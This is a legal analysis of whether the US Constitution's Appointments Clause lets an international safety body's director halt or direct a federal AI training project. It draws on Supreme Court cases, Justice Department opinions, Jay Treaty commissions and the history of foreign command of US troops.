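# Could international officials lawfully direct a US-controlled AI project? The Appointments Clause objection

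## What the Appointments Clause requires and how an AI project could breach it

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the US Constitution, sets out how the federal government may appoint its officers. It covers cabinet secretaries and Supreme Court justices, as well as many lesser-known officials, such as the judges who hear patent challenges. Courts have thrown out decisions because the official who made them was improperly appointed. The Clause matters for international control of artificial intelligence (AI) because no US authority appointed the officials of an international body to their posts. An arrangement that lets such an official direct part of the federal government may therefore be unconstitutional.

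Suppose federal employees at a government data center in the United States are training a large AI model under an agreement that gives an international safety body a say in the work. The body's director, a Norwegian elected by the member states, concludes that the training run has become dangerous and orders the employees to stop it. Their American supervisor wants to continue. If the agreement obliges the employees to obey the director, someone whom neither the President nor the Senate helped appoint has used the power of the US government. Whether she was right about the danger hardly matters here. No court has ruled on an order like hers.

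A project of this kind is US-controlled in the sense that its computers, staff and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are all under federal authority, though an international body has some say over them. The federal authority creates the difficulty. A private company that agreed by contract to follow the same director's orders might break other laws, but it would probably not breach the Clause, because it would have no federal power to hand over.

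### The text and its purpose

Under the Clause, the President nominates, and "with the Advice and Consent of the Senate" appoints, ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States" whose posts exist by law. For "inferior Officers", Congress may by law let the President alone, the courts of law or the heads of departments make the appointment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, these are the only ways to appoint officers of the United States. They do not include election by the member states of an international organization.

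These words apply regardless of nationality. The Norwegian director's position is a problem because foreign governments helped to choose her and no authority named in the Clause appointed her. An American elected by the same states would raise the same problem.

The appointment route matters partly because it lets the public know whom to blame. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* (2021), quoted Alexander Hamilton's remark that the blame for a bad nomination "would fall upon the president singly and absolutely"; the Senate then shares the blame for confirming the nominee. Thousands of officials use executive power in the President's name, and Roberts reasoned that this power is legitimate because it comes down "a clear and effective chain of command" from the one person on whom all the people vote. The Justice Department's Office of Legal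 Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind courts, mentioned a further safeguard in *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007). Congress can impeach a civil officer and bar that person from ever holding federal office again, but it could hardly do that to the head of an international body.

The Clause also keeps the power to appoint in few hands. In the Supreme Court's *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), Justice Blackmun traced this aim to the American revolutionaries' anger at how the Crown had handed out offices, and wrote that "widely distributed appointment power subverts democratic government." He also wrote, "Neither Congress nor the Executive can agree to waive this structural protection." So the US government's consent to the director's powers in an international agreement would not by itself make those powers lawful,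 even if Congress passed a statute approving them and the President signed it.

### Officers and employees

Most people on the federal payroll are employees, and the Clause does not govern how agencies hire them. The modern line between employees and officers comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to a campaign finance law. Members of Congress had appointed several members of the Federal Election Commission, which could write rules, decide which candidates were eligible for public funds and sue people who broke the law. The Court held that people appointed to federal posts are officers if they use "significant authority" under US law. Lawyers still dispute how broad that phrase is. The Court also held that the Commission, with its members appointed that way, could not use its powers to make rules, decide eligibility or sue. It could still investigate and gather and publish information,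 because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. The Court also let the Commission's past acts stand, which gave Congress a chance to repair the law, as the Congressional Research Service recounts.

*Freytag* made it clear that an official can be an officer without having the last word. A group of taxpayers had claimed about $1.5 billion in losses from a tax shelter, and their case went to a special trial judge of the US Tax Court, whom that court's chief judge had appointed. In a case of this size the special trial judge could only hear the evidence and draft an opinion, which a regular judge would then adopt or not. The government argued that this made him a mere aide. The Supreme Court disagreed, because special trial judges took testimony, ran trials, ruled on evidence and could enforce orders to hand it over, all with a good deal of discretion. In small cases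 they could also decide the outcome themselves, and the Court refused to treat the same person as an officer for some duties and an employee for others. (The taxpayers lost anyway: the Tax Court is one of the "Courts of Law" that may appoint inferior officers.)

The Supreme Court's *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018) applied the same reasoning to the securities regulator's five administrative law judges, who had been selected by agency staff rather than the commissioners. One of them had found that an investment adviser named Raymond Lucia broke the law. The Court held that an officer is someone who occupies a "continuing" position established by law and exercises significant authority. The judges met both conditions because they held career posts created by statute and had nearly all the tools of a federal trial judge, and their rulings became the agency's own if the commissioners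 chose not to review them. The Court ordered a new hearing for Lucia before a different judge, even if the original judge had since been validly appointed.

Of these two conditions, "continuing" is easier to apply to the Norwegian director. A fixed term does not make a post temporary if the next occupant takes over the same duties. The Court's classic example of a post that fails the test comes from an 1879 case about a surgeon who examined pensioners only when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him. The director's post is different because it is a standing position in a standing body. "Established by law" is harder to apply because an international organization, rather than Congress, may have created her post.

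### Principal and inferior officers

If someone is an officer, a court must then decide whether the Senate has to confirm the appointment. Principal officers, who include at least the heads of departments, need Senate confirmation. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) concerned civilian judges whom the Secretary of Transportation had appointed to the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court. The convicted men argued that the judges needed Senate confirmation because reviewing grave sentences was such important work. Justice Scalia rejected that argument and wrote that officers are inferior, however important their work, if it is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. The judges met this test because the Coast Guard's chief lawyer could remove them from their judicial assignments without cause, and a higher military court inside the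 executive branch could reverse their decisions.

The patent judges in *Arthrex* did not fit it. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed all of the more than 200 judges, three of whom had canceled a company's patent on a surgical device. The Director of the Patent and Trademark Office, whom the Senate had confirmed, set their pay and chose who sat on each panel, but he could not review their decisions. Once they had ruled and any appeal was over, the law required him to issue a certificate putting their ruling into effect. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was too much power for inferior officers, and it fixed the problem by letting the Director review their decisions. The possibility of appeal to an ordinary federal court was not enough, because the judges were using executive power and somebody answerable to the President had to be able to correct them. Roberts wrote that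 the chain of command ran from the patent judges to the Director, when it should run the other way. The American supervisor at the data center would be in a position much like the Director's, carrying out a decision she could not change. The Court said it was not addressing supervision outside adjudication, so *Arthrex* would apply to an AI project only by analogy.

The latest of these rulings, the Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), concerned the Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 unpaid medical experts that grades screenings and preventive drugs. Until 2010 the Task Force only gave advice, and its members were not officers. The Affordable Care Act then required most health insurers to cover, at no cost to the patient, anything the Task Force graded "A" or "B". That change made the members officers, which nobody in the case contested, so the Court did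 not need to argue for it. The parties disputed the members' rank. The Court held by six votes to three that they were inferior officers, because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could dismiss them at will and could review and block a recommendation in the year or more before it bound anyone. The Secretary could not force the Task Force to award an "A" in the first place, but this did not change the result.

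If the Clause covers the Norwegian director and she has no American superior below the President, she would on this reasoning be a principal officer, so the President would have to nominate her and the Senate would have to confirm her. Giving a cabinet secretary the power to dismiss and overrule her might make her an inferior officer. But even an inferior officer must be appointed by the President, a court or a department head, so close American supervision would not make an appointment by foreign governments lawful.

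### Staff, facilities and decisions about models

The legal risk of letting an international body direct part of a project probably depends on which part it directs. The Congressional Research Service reports the Office of Legal Counsel's view that building security, mail and the upkeep of the physical plant involve no significant authority, because they neither affect the legal rights of outsiders nor set important policy. On that view, a foreign engineer could decide when to service the cooling system without breaching the clause. Letting the engineer decide which governments or companies received computing time would be much harder to defend.

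Powers to direct staff vary in a similar way. Assigning a programmer to one experiment rather than another looks like internal management. The power to hire, to discipline, or to give orders that override those of an employee's superior goes further, because it displaces the chain of command that the Court described in *Arthrex*. The Justice Department also counts the command of military force as a sovereign function, even when it does not involve carrying out a statute. That could matter if the project sat inside a defense agency.

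The most consequential decisions are whether to begin or halt a training run, whether to deploy a finished model and on what terms, and whether to release its weights. Releasing the weights is effectively final, because no later official can recall the copies. Deployment terms that bound outside users could resemble rulemaking, which the Court has recognized as significant authority. It is less certain that deploying a model through contracts would count as significant authority. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2007 that the power to sign contracts for the government does count, but the courts have not settled the matter.

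The order to stop the training run directs staff to enter the commands, idles the machines, and cancels or delays a model that the government had decided to build. Yet it doesn't fit well into the kinds of power that the Court has so far identified as significant, which are making rules, enforcing the law and presiding over hearings. That list is not closed. A lawyer defending the arrangement would say that pausing a research program is internal management on a large scale. An opponent would reply that few choices about such a program involve more policy than whether it continues. The opponent's argument seems stronger, though none of the six rulings compels it.

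The agreement's drafters also could not make a director an employee rather than an officer by adding minor duties to one major power. A director who spent eleven months of the year approving maintenance schedules, and could order the release of a model's weights in the twelfth, would still have significant authority. In *Freytag*, the special trial judges were officers even though some of their duties were less significant.

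### Advice, vetoes and binding orders

The risk also depends on whether American officials must follow the international body. If it only advises, an American official can ignore it, and the Clause should present no obstacle. The Task Force before 2010 is the clearest example. The federal appeals court in Washington has gone somewhat further. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it accepted that unappointed staff may devise and even carry out policies, as long as a properly appointed official has final authority.

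Advice can be hard to distinguish from an order. In *Freytag* the special trial judge formally filed an opinion that ran to 44 printed pages with its appendix, and the chief judge adopted it as the court's own the same day. The taxpayers pointed to this, but the Court was "not inclined to assume" a rubber stamp and noted that the chief judge had a duty to review the work. This suggests that an American official could always follow the international body's recommendations without turning them into orders, provided she was legally free to refuse. If an agreement obliged her to accept them, they would be orders whatever the agreement called them, because she would only be formalizing other people's decisions, as the Director did when issuing certificates in *Arthrex*.

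A veto is harder to classify. Suppose the United States may not release a model's weights unless the international body consents. The body could block a release but not order one. None of the six cases involved an outsider with a veto over a US officer, and the closest material supports arguments on both sides. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court treated the Secretary's power to block the Task Force's recommendations as a mark of his superiority over it, and thought it enough that he could block recommendations without being able to compel them. On that reasoning, a foreign board that can block an American official's decisions has the kind of power a superior has. On the other hand, only American officials could initiate action, and a government that promises not to act without someone else's agreement has arguably limited itself without delegating anything.

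The binding order is the most legally vulnerable of these arrangements, because it requires federal employees to obey someone outside their chain of command. But a veto can have nearly the same effect as an order. If the agreement required the body's consent for each further week of training, the director could end the run by withholding consent, without instructing anyone. A court would have to decide whether that difference in form matters.

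### Whether the Clause reaches an outsider at all

All the precedents that come near this problem involve two questions. The first is whether the person holds a position that the Clause covers. If not, the second is whether the Clause forbids giving that person federal power.

The second question is whether the Clause applies to someone who has significant authority but holds no American office. Employees fall outside the Clause because their authority is too slight, but it is much less clear that such a person does too. *Lucia* can be read either way. If the Clause applies only to people in continuing positions established by law, a challenge to the Norwegian director fails at the outset, and the less Congress does to create a post for her, the safer she is from challenge. The appeals court in Washington remarked in 2012 that it would be "anomalous" if officials with significant authority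 escaped the Clause merely because nobody had formally created their positions. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that using such authority outside an office that Congress created or authorized is itself a violation. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the question as undecided by the Supreme Court.

In a 2007 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that Congress could not, to take an extreme case, hire a contractor to supervise the Justice Department and then claim that the Clause was irrelevant because the office of Attorney General no longer existed. An international director with command of a federal AI project looks much like that contractor, except that she owes her job to an organization of states rather than to the US government. In a footnote, the Office set aside any separate constitutional limits on delegating power outside the federal government.

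## Treaty commissioners, arbitrators and the Justice Department's two tests

In the 1790s the United States let commissioners, including some chosen by the British king, decide how much money it owed. Justice Department lawyers still rely on that precedent to decide who needs an appointment under the Clause, but they have read it in two ways. In 1995 they concluded that members of international bodies who do not represent the United States fall outside the Clause. In 2007 they abandoned the rule behind that conclusion without saying whether the conclusion still held. The Norwegian director's position depends largely on which opinion is right.

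### The Jay Treaty commissions

Under Jay's Treaty, which the United States and Britain negotiated in 1794, three commissioners had to decide which river was the St. Croix, which an earlier treaty had made part of the border. Each government chose one commissioner, those two chose the third, and their decision was final.

A separate board handled debts that Americans had owed British merchants since before the peace. Legal obstacles in the United States had kept the merchants from collecting them. Each side appointed two of the board's five members, and those four chose the fifth, by lot if they could not agree. The board decided whether a claim was just and how much the creditor should receive, and the United States promised to pay the award in coin. The American members could be outvoted, so the Treasury might have to pay an award decided by people whom no American authority had appointed.

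The treaty left the choice of the American commissioners to the President, with the Senate's consent, but its opponents noticed that the Clause gives no role to a foreign king or to the drawing of lots. As the Justice Department recounted in 2007, a pamphleteer who signed himself Cato objected to the idea that "his Britannic majesty should exercise the right of appointing judges." Alexander Hamilton replied that the commissioners were "not in a strict sense OFFICERS. They are arbitrators between the two Countries." He added that governments had in practice appointed "special Agents for special purposes" without using the constitutional procedure for officers. Thomas Jefferson, for example, later sent Daniel Smith, a sitting senator, to make treaties with the Cherokee without asking the Senate to confirm him for the mission. Smith kept his seat, although the Constitution bars members of Congress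 from holding federal office.

Hamilton's answer suited the commissions better than it would suit a standing body. Each commission had a limited set of questions to answer and would then dissolve. The commissioners also did not command anyone in the federal government. After they made an award, American officials were responsible for paying it.

Attorney General John Griggs reasoned in much the same way a century later. In 1898 he considered a commissioner whom the President had appointed, under another treaty with Britain, to judge claims over the seizure of British ships in the Bering Sea. Griggs concluded that the commissioner held no "office" within the meaning of a federal statute, because he had a list of named claims to decide and his job would end when he finished, perhaps within months. In 1900 Griggs considered arbitrators whom the President alone would name, for six years, to an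 international list from which countries in dispute could pick a panel. He concluded that they would not hold offices either, because they might never hear a case and so had no continuing duties. He also gave a different reason, that they would exercise no part of American sovereignty, since they would be working for the two nations that had picked them.

Only the last of these points helps the Norwegian director. Her post is permanent, but she can argue that she serves the member states and not the United States. Still, Griggs was writing about people who settled disputes between governments, and he had no reason to consider someone who gives orders to American employees.

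### One case, a binding result and no office

Griggs drew on a line of Supreme Court decisions about what makes a job an office. In *United States v. Hartwell* (1868), a Treasury clerk faced charges under an embezzlement law that applied to public officers. The Court wrote that an office "embraces the ideas of tenure, duration, emolument [pay], and duties." It held that the clerk was an officer because the law fixed his salary, his duties were permanent, and he would have kept his place if his superior had left. The Court contrasted this with a government contract, which is limited in time and specific in its objects. In *United States v. Germaine* (1879), it applied the same ideas to a surgeon who examined pensioners on request for a fee per examination, and held that he was not an officer.

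Unlike those two cases, which were about criminal statutes, *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890) was about the Appointments Clause itself. It also involved an outsider whose decision bound the government. Customs officials calculated duties from the value of the imported goods, and an importer who thought their valuation too high could demand a new one. The collector of customs then picked a "discreet and experienced merchant" to reappraise the goods with a general appraiser, who worked for the government. If the two agreed, neither the importer nor the government could contest their valuation.

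If customs officials valued a shipment of cloth at $12,000 and the duty was half the value, the importer would owe $6,000. If the merchant and the general appraiser then settled on $10,000, the duty would fall to $5,000, and a decision that a private trader had helped make would cost the Treasury $1,000. The Court still held unanimously that the merchant was not an officer, because he was an expert whom the collector had selected for one case, had "no general functions," and had no right to sit in the next case.

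So a person can make a final decision that costs the government money without holding an office. It is less clear whether this is because the merchant was not in federal service or because his job ended with the case. The answer doesn't affect an ordinary arbitrator, since both are true of him. But a standing international director is outside federal service and has continuing duties, so whether she holds an office depends on which reason matters.

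### The 1995 opinion and the dispute over *Buckley*

In the late 1980s the executive branch took a broad view of the Appointments Clause. William Barr, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told Congress in 1989 that the government could not enter binding arbitration unless someone named in the Clause appointed the arbitrators, which seldom happens. The same year, the Office advised that the Clause barred private whistleblowers from suing on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. It also sent agency lawyers a general memorandum that took a similarly broad view.

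This view came from *Buckley*, where the Supreme Court wrote that the election commission's enforcement and rulemaking powers could "be exercised only by 'Officers of the United States.'" If the Court meant that literally, anyone who uses significant federal authority, including the Norwegian director, needs a proper appointment, whoever employs them.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected that reading in *Constitutional Limitations on Federal Government Participation in Binding Arbitration* (1995). It concluded that a person is an officer under the Clause only if they hold a position of employment, within the federal government, that carries significant authority. Arbitrators whose rulings bind the government plainly have significant authority, but they take on a single matter, set their own fees and then leave, so they are at most independent contractors.

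The Office's main argument about *Buckley* was that the Court had cited *Germaine* and *Auffmordt* with approval, so the broad reading would mean it had silently overruled cases it was relying on. The Office also pointed out that nobody in *Buckley* doubted that the election commissioners worked for the federal government, so the Court had no need to consider people who did not. A separate doctrine, non-delegation, already limits how far the government may hand its power to outsiders. There would be little need for that doctrine here if the Appointments Clause prohibited every significant transfer.

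The Office also argued that the Supreme Court had since upheld several such transfers without mentioning the Clause. In 1985, for example, the Court approved a law that sent disputes between companies to private arbitrators, with very little review by the courts. This is weaker evidence than *Germaine* and *Auffmordt*, as the Office partly conceded, because the people challenging those laws may have failed to raise the point. But the argument from *Germaine* and *Auffmordt* shows only that *Buckley* left room for people like the surgeon and the merchant. Both worked case by case, so neither decision establishes that a permanent outsider can have federal power.

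The Department's environmental lawyers had suggested reading *Auffmordt* more narrowly, to cover only experts' judgments within their expertise and not decisions about policy or law. On that reading, the Norwegian director could perhaps rule on how likely a model was to help someone build a weapon, but not on whether the risk was worth taking. The Office replied that nothing in the Clause or the Court's opinion supported the distinction.

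The Office withdrew the relevant parts of four of its opinions from 1987 to 1990, including the one on whistleblowers. Its reasoning about state officials matters most for an AI project. In its view, a governor who receives powers under a federal statute does not become a federal officer, however large those powers are, because state law created the governorship and the statute only adds to its powers. The Office thought the same conclusion should apply to members of international bodies who do not represent the United States.

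The Justice Department's opinion devoted one sentence to this point, with a footnote citing Hamilton and Griggs's 1898 opinion. The footnote adds Griggs's argument that members of international commissions hold a post "emanating from the general treaty-making power" and from the foreign nations involved. That argument would cover permanent posts as well as temporary ones. But Hamilton and Griggs had temporary bodies in mind, and the Justice Department's opinion as a whole was about domestic arbitration, so it offers only weak support for a director who runs part of a federal project.

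The same analysis appeared the following year in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), which replaced the general memorandum of 1989. The Office also dismissed Appointments Clause objections to laws under which the federal government can act only if a state official, an Indian tribe or a private person agrees. If foreign boards are comparable to state officials, a foreign board's veto over the release of model weights would presumably raise no problem under the Clause either.

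The other point concerned bodies that are private or independent only in name. Congress had declared that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was not part of the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1995 that for constitutional purposes it was, because the government had created it to serve public objectives and permanently controlled its board. By the same reasoning, Congress could not escape the Clause by calling a safety board international if Congress had set up the board and let the President choose most of its members. A real international organization would be different because other countries help to control it.

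### The 2007 opinion

When the Office published the 1996 memorandum in 2002, an editor's note warned that parts of it might be inadequate. The Justice Department revisited the subject in 2007 and settled on two requirements. A position is an office if it is "continuing" and carries delegated sovereign authority, meaning power that the government lawfully confers to bind third parties, or the government itself, for the public benefit. The holder of an office need not be a federal employee.

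The historical case against the employment requirement is fairly strong. Most federal officers in the 1790s drew no government salary and lived on fees from the public. A consul could charge an American two dollars to authenticate a declaration. A rule limited to people on the regular payroll would have excluded many officials whom the founding generation regarded as officers. "Employment" also had a broader meaning in the old cases than it has now, and covered anyone the government engaged, including contractors. The Department's lawyers argued that the merchant's duties had decided *Auffmordt*. The Court had never said that a private person could not be an officer.

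They also rejected the idea, which the Office had accepted in 1995, that an officer must have independent discretion. Early customs inspectors and court clerks were officers even though they had little or none. If an agreement required the Norwegian director to halt any training run that crossed a fixed threshold on a safety test, her lack of discretion would not exempt her from the Clause.

Most contractors still fall outside the Clause under the 2007 test, but for a different reason than under the 1995 test. A company that builds a prison or prints a report supplies a service and has no governmental power. If a contractor did receive such power on a continuing basis, the Clause would apply despite the contract. The Department also accepted that the President could give an adviser great practical influence over several agencies, as long as the adviser had no legal power over any of them.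 Officials have governmental power if their decisions take effect without anyone else's approval. Early revenue officers, for example, could classify goods for tax. A taxpayer could appeal as far as the Treasury Secretary, but the classification was binding in the meantime. An international director whose orders took effect at once would therefore have governmental power even if a cabinet secretary could reverse them the next day.

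Managing government property is a harder case. Maine's highest court decided in 1822 that an agent who looked after the timber on public land was not an officer, and the Justice Department took this to mean that some property management is "proprietary" rather than sovereign. A lawyer defending the director might argue that she is only managing government property, in this case computers and model weights. But the timber agent worked under rules that the governor made and could change. In the Department's view, deciding who may use public property, or how to spend public money, is a sovereign function. If the director made the rules for the data center or controlled its budget, she would have considerably more power than the timber agent.

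State officials normally remain outside the Clause too. The Department reasoned that when state police enforce federal law, they generally use authority that comes from the people of their state. It did not repeat the Office's 1995 statement that the federal government may add any amount of power to an existing state post. In a footnote, the Department said, without explaining how, that "the constitutional analysis would differ" if a state officer could act only because federal law affirmatively authorized the action, and not because the state had authorized it or a federal barrier had been removed.

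That footnote undermines the comparison between international officials and governors, because an international official is much more like the state officer it describes than like an ordinary governor. A Norwegian elected by the member states gets whatever powers their organization has, such as the power to publish findings or suspend a member, but no power to command people who work for the US government. Any legal duty they have to obey her must come from US law, through either a statute or a treaty that has the force of domestic law.

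Because an office must be a continuing position, the Department could drop the employment test without upsetting many existing practices. Whistleblowers still needed no appointment, because each sues in a single case, and ordinary arbitration remained acceptable for much the same reason. The Jay Treaty commissions became the leading early example of temporary posts. A temporary post can still be an office, though, if it does not depend on one particular person, lasts a substantial time and involves more than incidental duties. The Department's example was the independent counsels who used to investigate senior officials. Each counsel's job was temporary, but it could last for years and came with a staff and a prosecutor's powers. A director appointed for a single three-year training program might also hold an office.

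### The director under each test

Under the 1995 test, the Norwegian director is not an officer. The member states appoint and pay her, and her post exists whether or not the United States gives her additional powers, such as the power to order the release of the model's weights. The conclusion would change if Congress created a federal post, such as administrator of the AI project, and gave it to whoever led the international body. The Office of Legal Counsel described the equivalent arrangement with state officers as the "prototype" of a violation, because Congress would be creating a federal office and choosing who held it.

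Under the 2007 test, the director is probably an officer, at least if she can give binding orders. An order to stop the training run would bind the government, and her position is permanent. The best reply is Griggs's point from 1900 that people who serve other nations exercise no American sovereignty. That reply works well if the director only decides whether the United States has broken the agreement and leaves American officials to respond. It is much less convincing if she tells federal employees what to do, since their duty to obey has to come from American law.

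It is less certain whether the Appointments Clause allows an international board to hold a veto. The Office of Legal Counsel saw no problem with consent requirements in 1996, but it relied on the employment test, which it later abandoned. Under the 2007 definition, one could argue either that a board with a veto binds the government by preventing it from acting, or that the board has received no power to act for the government.

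Arbitration of single disputes would probably satisfy both tests. The agreement could set safety limits and, whenever the two sides disagreed about whether a planned run exceeded them, have each side choose one arbitrator and those two choose a third. The panel would decide the question and dissolve, much like the St. Croix commission. Even a permanent list of possible arbitrators should be acceptable on Griggs's reasoning. But if the same three people heard a new dispute every few weeks, they would start to look like a standing regulator. The procedure might also be too slow if someone thought a run posed an immediate danger.

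The 2007 opinion matters more than the 1995 one for anyone drafting an agreement today, because it is later and in it the Justice Department expressly called the employment test an error. But it does not decide whether officials of standing international bodies are officers. It discusses treaty commissioners as examples of people with temporary work, and it leaves open whether a treaty can create a federal office, or whether a post created by treaty falls outside the Clause because no statute established it. A court could also prefer the 1995 view.

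Even if the Clause did not apply, the arrangement might still breach the separate limits on delegating power outside the federal government, which the Department left aside in 2007. Its Office of Legal Counsel had identified some of these limits in 1995. The Office did not think that the President's duty to see the laws faithfully executed prevented arbitration. In 1838 the Supreme Court had already made the Postmaster General pay what a Treasury official, acting as arbitrator under a statute, decided that he owed. The Office thought that an arbitration panel could settle a dispute about something the government had done, but could not take unreviewable control of how government lawyers conduct their cases. By analogy, a panel could perhaps rule that a training run had broken an agreement, but could not direct the project from day to day.

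The Office also concluded that no arbitrator can bind the President in using the commander-in-chief or foreign affairs powers, even if a statute says otherwise or the President has agreed to be bound. If the armed forces ran the AI project, the President could invoke this rule to disregard a panel's decision to stop it. A civilian project might raise the same problem if the decision were about sharing the model with an ally.

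## American troops and civil staff under foreign direction

American soldiers have often taken direction from foreign generals who held no US appointment, which is the closest precedent for the Norwegian director's order. It is closer than the Jay Treaty commissions because the generals directed federal personnel, while the commissioners only told the Treasury what it owed. The Justice Department has defended the practice under presidents of both parties, and in 2004 a federal judge held that it did not breach the Appointments Clause. But the defense depends heavily on the President's role as commander in chief, and foreign commanders have had less power over American troops than their titles suggest.

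### Foch and the dispute over UN command

In the spring of 1918, with the Allied armies in retreat, President Woodrow Wilson agreed to place American forces under the French general Ferdinand Foch. Their commander, General John Pershing, told Foch, "all that we have are yours; use them as you wish." *Peacekeeping*, a 2001 Congressional Research Service report, states that about two million American soldiers served under Foch's coordination. Despite Pershing's offer, the United States tried to keep its troops together under an American army command, although emergencies often put whole divisions under French or British corps commanders.

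The same report counts at least 17 operations since 1900 in which the United States placed troops under a foreign commander. Its history starts earlier, with the Marquis de Lafayette, who led 2,000 of George Washington's soldiers. His case does not help answer the Appointments Clause objection, because he held a commission from the Continental Congress and the clause did not yet exist.

The practice caused little argument until the early 1990s. Since 1949 the President could lend the United Nations up to 1,000 military personnel for noncombat duties, but during the Cold War the United States mostly contributed air transport. When American troops began to serve under UN commanders, some members of Congress objected that this compromised US sovereignty and made soldiers' lives depend on officers from unfamiliar armies. In 1995 the House passed a bill restricting the practice, but the Senate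 did not. President Bill Clinton vetoed a defense bill that year, partly because it contained a similar restriction.

Another bill, H.R. 3308, followed in 1996. It would have cut off defense funds for any unit under UN control if the senior commander of the UN force was a foreigner, or an American who was not an active-duty officer. The President could have waived the ban by certifying, normally 15 days ahead, that the arrangement served national security, and by sending Congress a report on eleven subjects. The bill exempted NATO operations, so its sponsors evidently objected more to the UN than to foreign command itself. The Appointments Clause does not distinguish between NATO and UN command, since a French general in NATO and a Kenyan general in a UN force both lack a US appointment.

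### What a foreign commander can and cannot do

A general with full command of a unit is responsible for almost everything about it, including its training, pay, promotions and discipline. In the American forces this authority ultimately belongs to the President, and foreign commanders do not receive it. They usually receive operational control, which is the power to organize and coordinate units and direct their tasks for a particular mission and a limited time. Tactical control is narrower and covers the local movements that a task requires.

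Suppose a French general with operational control in Kosovo wants an American company to guard a bridge. He can assign the job and decide when it starts. If the American captain does it badly, the general can complain to the captain's superiors but cannot demote or court-martial him. According to the Congressional Research Service, the general also cannot break up the company or share out its supplies.

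American troops in a multinational force also keep an American officer above them. A directive Clinton issued in 1994 let US commanders in UN operations report separately to their American superiors, and required them to refer to those superiors any order that was illegal or outside the agreed mission. The United States also reserved the right to take any action it thought necessary to protect its forces. H.R. 3308 would have required the President to tell Congress, for each new mission, how far US commanders could decline illegal or out-of-mission orders while waiting for instructions from their American superiors, and whether the United States could withdraw its troops at any time.

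The right to decline orders is fairly narrow. If an order is lawful and within the mission, an American commander who thinks it is foolish can question it and report her doubts, but she would normally have to carry it out unless her superiors step in. The supervisor at the data center is in much the same position, because she disagrees with the director's order but does not think it is illegal.

### The 1996 opinion and its footnote

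The White House asked the Justice Department whether H.R. 3308 was constitutional. Walter Dellinger, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, answered no in *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996). He argued that the Constitution lets only the President, as commander in chief, choose who exercises operational control. Congress may set general rules for the armed forces, but it cannot stop the President from deciding that a mission would go better under a foreign commander. Dellinger also argued that the bill interfered with diplomacy, because the success of a peacekeeping mission might depend on the commander's nationality. In his view, the waiver did not save the bill, because Congress cannot attach conditions to a power it has no right to take away.

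The Office took the same position under President George W. Bush. Its *Constitutional Issues Raised by Commerce, Justice and State Appropriations Bill* (2001) objected to a funding restriction that had first appeared in 1996. It barred funding for UN peacekeeping missions that put US forces under a foreign national, unless the President's military advisers had recommended taking part and the President had passed their recommendation to Congress.

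These opinions address whether Congress may stop the President from using a foreign commander. The Appointments Clause question is whether the President may use one even if Congress agrees. The Office of Legal Counsel dealt with that question in one sentence of a footnote in 1996. It had cited a 1956 opinion that let President Dwight Eisenhower make a Marine officer a temporary brigadier general, although the selection board had not recommended him. That opinion relied mainly on the President's power to appoint officers, so the office had to explain why that power was not at issue for foreign commanders. It wrote that they would perform specific military functions at the President's request "but would not be serving in federal offices."

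The footnote gives no further reason. It cites a memorandum from September 1995, the month the Office adopted its rule that only federal employees can be officers. A French general works for France and so is clearly not an officer under that rule.

The question is harder under the 2007 test, which drops the employment requirement and treats military command as sovereign authority. Operational control is much of that command, so a foreign commander would fall outside the Clause only if his position were temporary or if the United States had not really delegated its authority to him.

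Foch's position was temporary because it depended on the war, but some later positions are not. In 2001, 865 Americans were serving under a Canadian commander in the Sinai, in a force that the Congressional Research Service described as relatively permanent. Its report noted that American units there rotated every six to twelve months, but the 2007 test concerns the commander's position, which continues when those units leave.

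A better argument is that the United States has not delegated its authority. An American officer passes on the foreign commander's instructions, the soldier's legal duty is to obey that officer, and the President can end the arrangement. But the American officer is not free to treat the instructions as advice, so the foreign commander has more than influence. The Department probably did not mean in 2007 to condemn a practice it had defended six years earlier, but the 1996 footnote no longer explains why the practice is lawful.

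### The soldier who refused the UN cap

In 1995 Michael New, an Army medic, learned that his unit would join a UN force in Macedonia. His American commanders ordered the soldiers to add a blue UN patch and cap to their uniforms. New thought that wearing them would shift his allegiance to the UN, so he asked for a transfer or an honorable discharge, but the Army refused both. He then reported to formation in his ordinary uniform. A court-martial convicted him of disobeying a lawful order and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. His unit left without him, so he never took an order from a UN officer.

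New argued that the uniform order was unlawful because the deployment was unlawful. One of his reasons was that the deployment would have put him under a foreign officer not appointed as the Clause requires. The military courts did not decide that point. The trial judge found that the President and US commanders had kept command authority, whatever operational control others had. He also ruled that the deployment raised a "political question," one that courts leave to the elected branches. In 1999 Judge Toomey adopted the trial judge's findings for the Army's appeals court in *United States v. New*. Chief Judge Crawford (2001) reached the same result for the highest military court in *United States v. Michael G. New*. She wrote that a soldier's own reading of the law could not justify disobedience.

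In the civilian case *United States Ex Rel. New v. Rumsfeld*, Judge Paul Friedman (2004) thought the military courts had been wrong to treat all of New's objections to the deployment as a single political question. He considered the Appointments Clause claim separately and rejected it on the merits. He called it "a dubious proposition" that the UN officers used any power under US law. If they did, it was only for a limited time and purpose, on terms the President had set. Friedman concluded that they lacked significant authority and so were not officers of the United States.

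New also claimed that the President had given away his role as commander in chief. Friedman held that this was a political question, because courts have no workable standard for deciding when a President has handed over too much command.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the result but did not adopt Friedman's reasoning on the Appointments Clause. Judge Williams (2006), in *United States ex rel. Michael G. New v. Donald H. Rumsfeld*, accepted the military courts' view that the dispute about the deployment was a political question. He admitted that this view "might be highly contestable in another context" and noted that courts had decided other claims under the Clause. He accepted it because he thought that letting soldiers disobey first and argue about the Constitution afterward would threaten military discipline.

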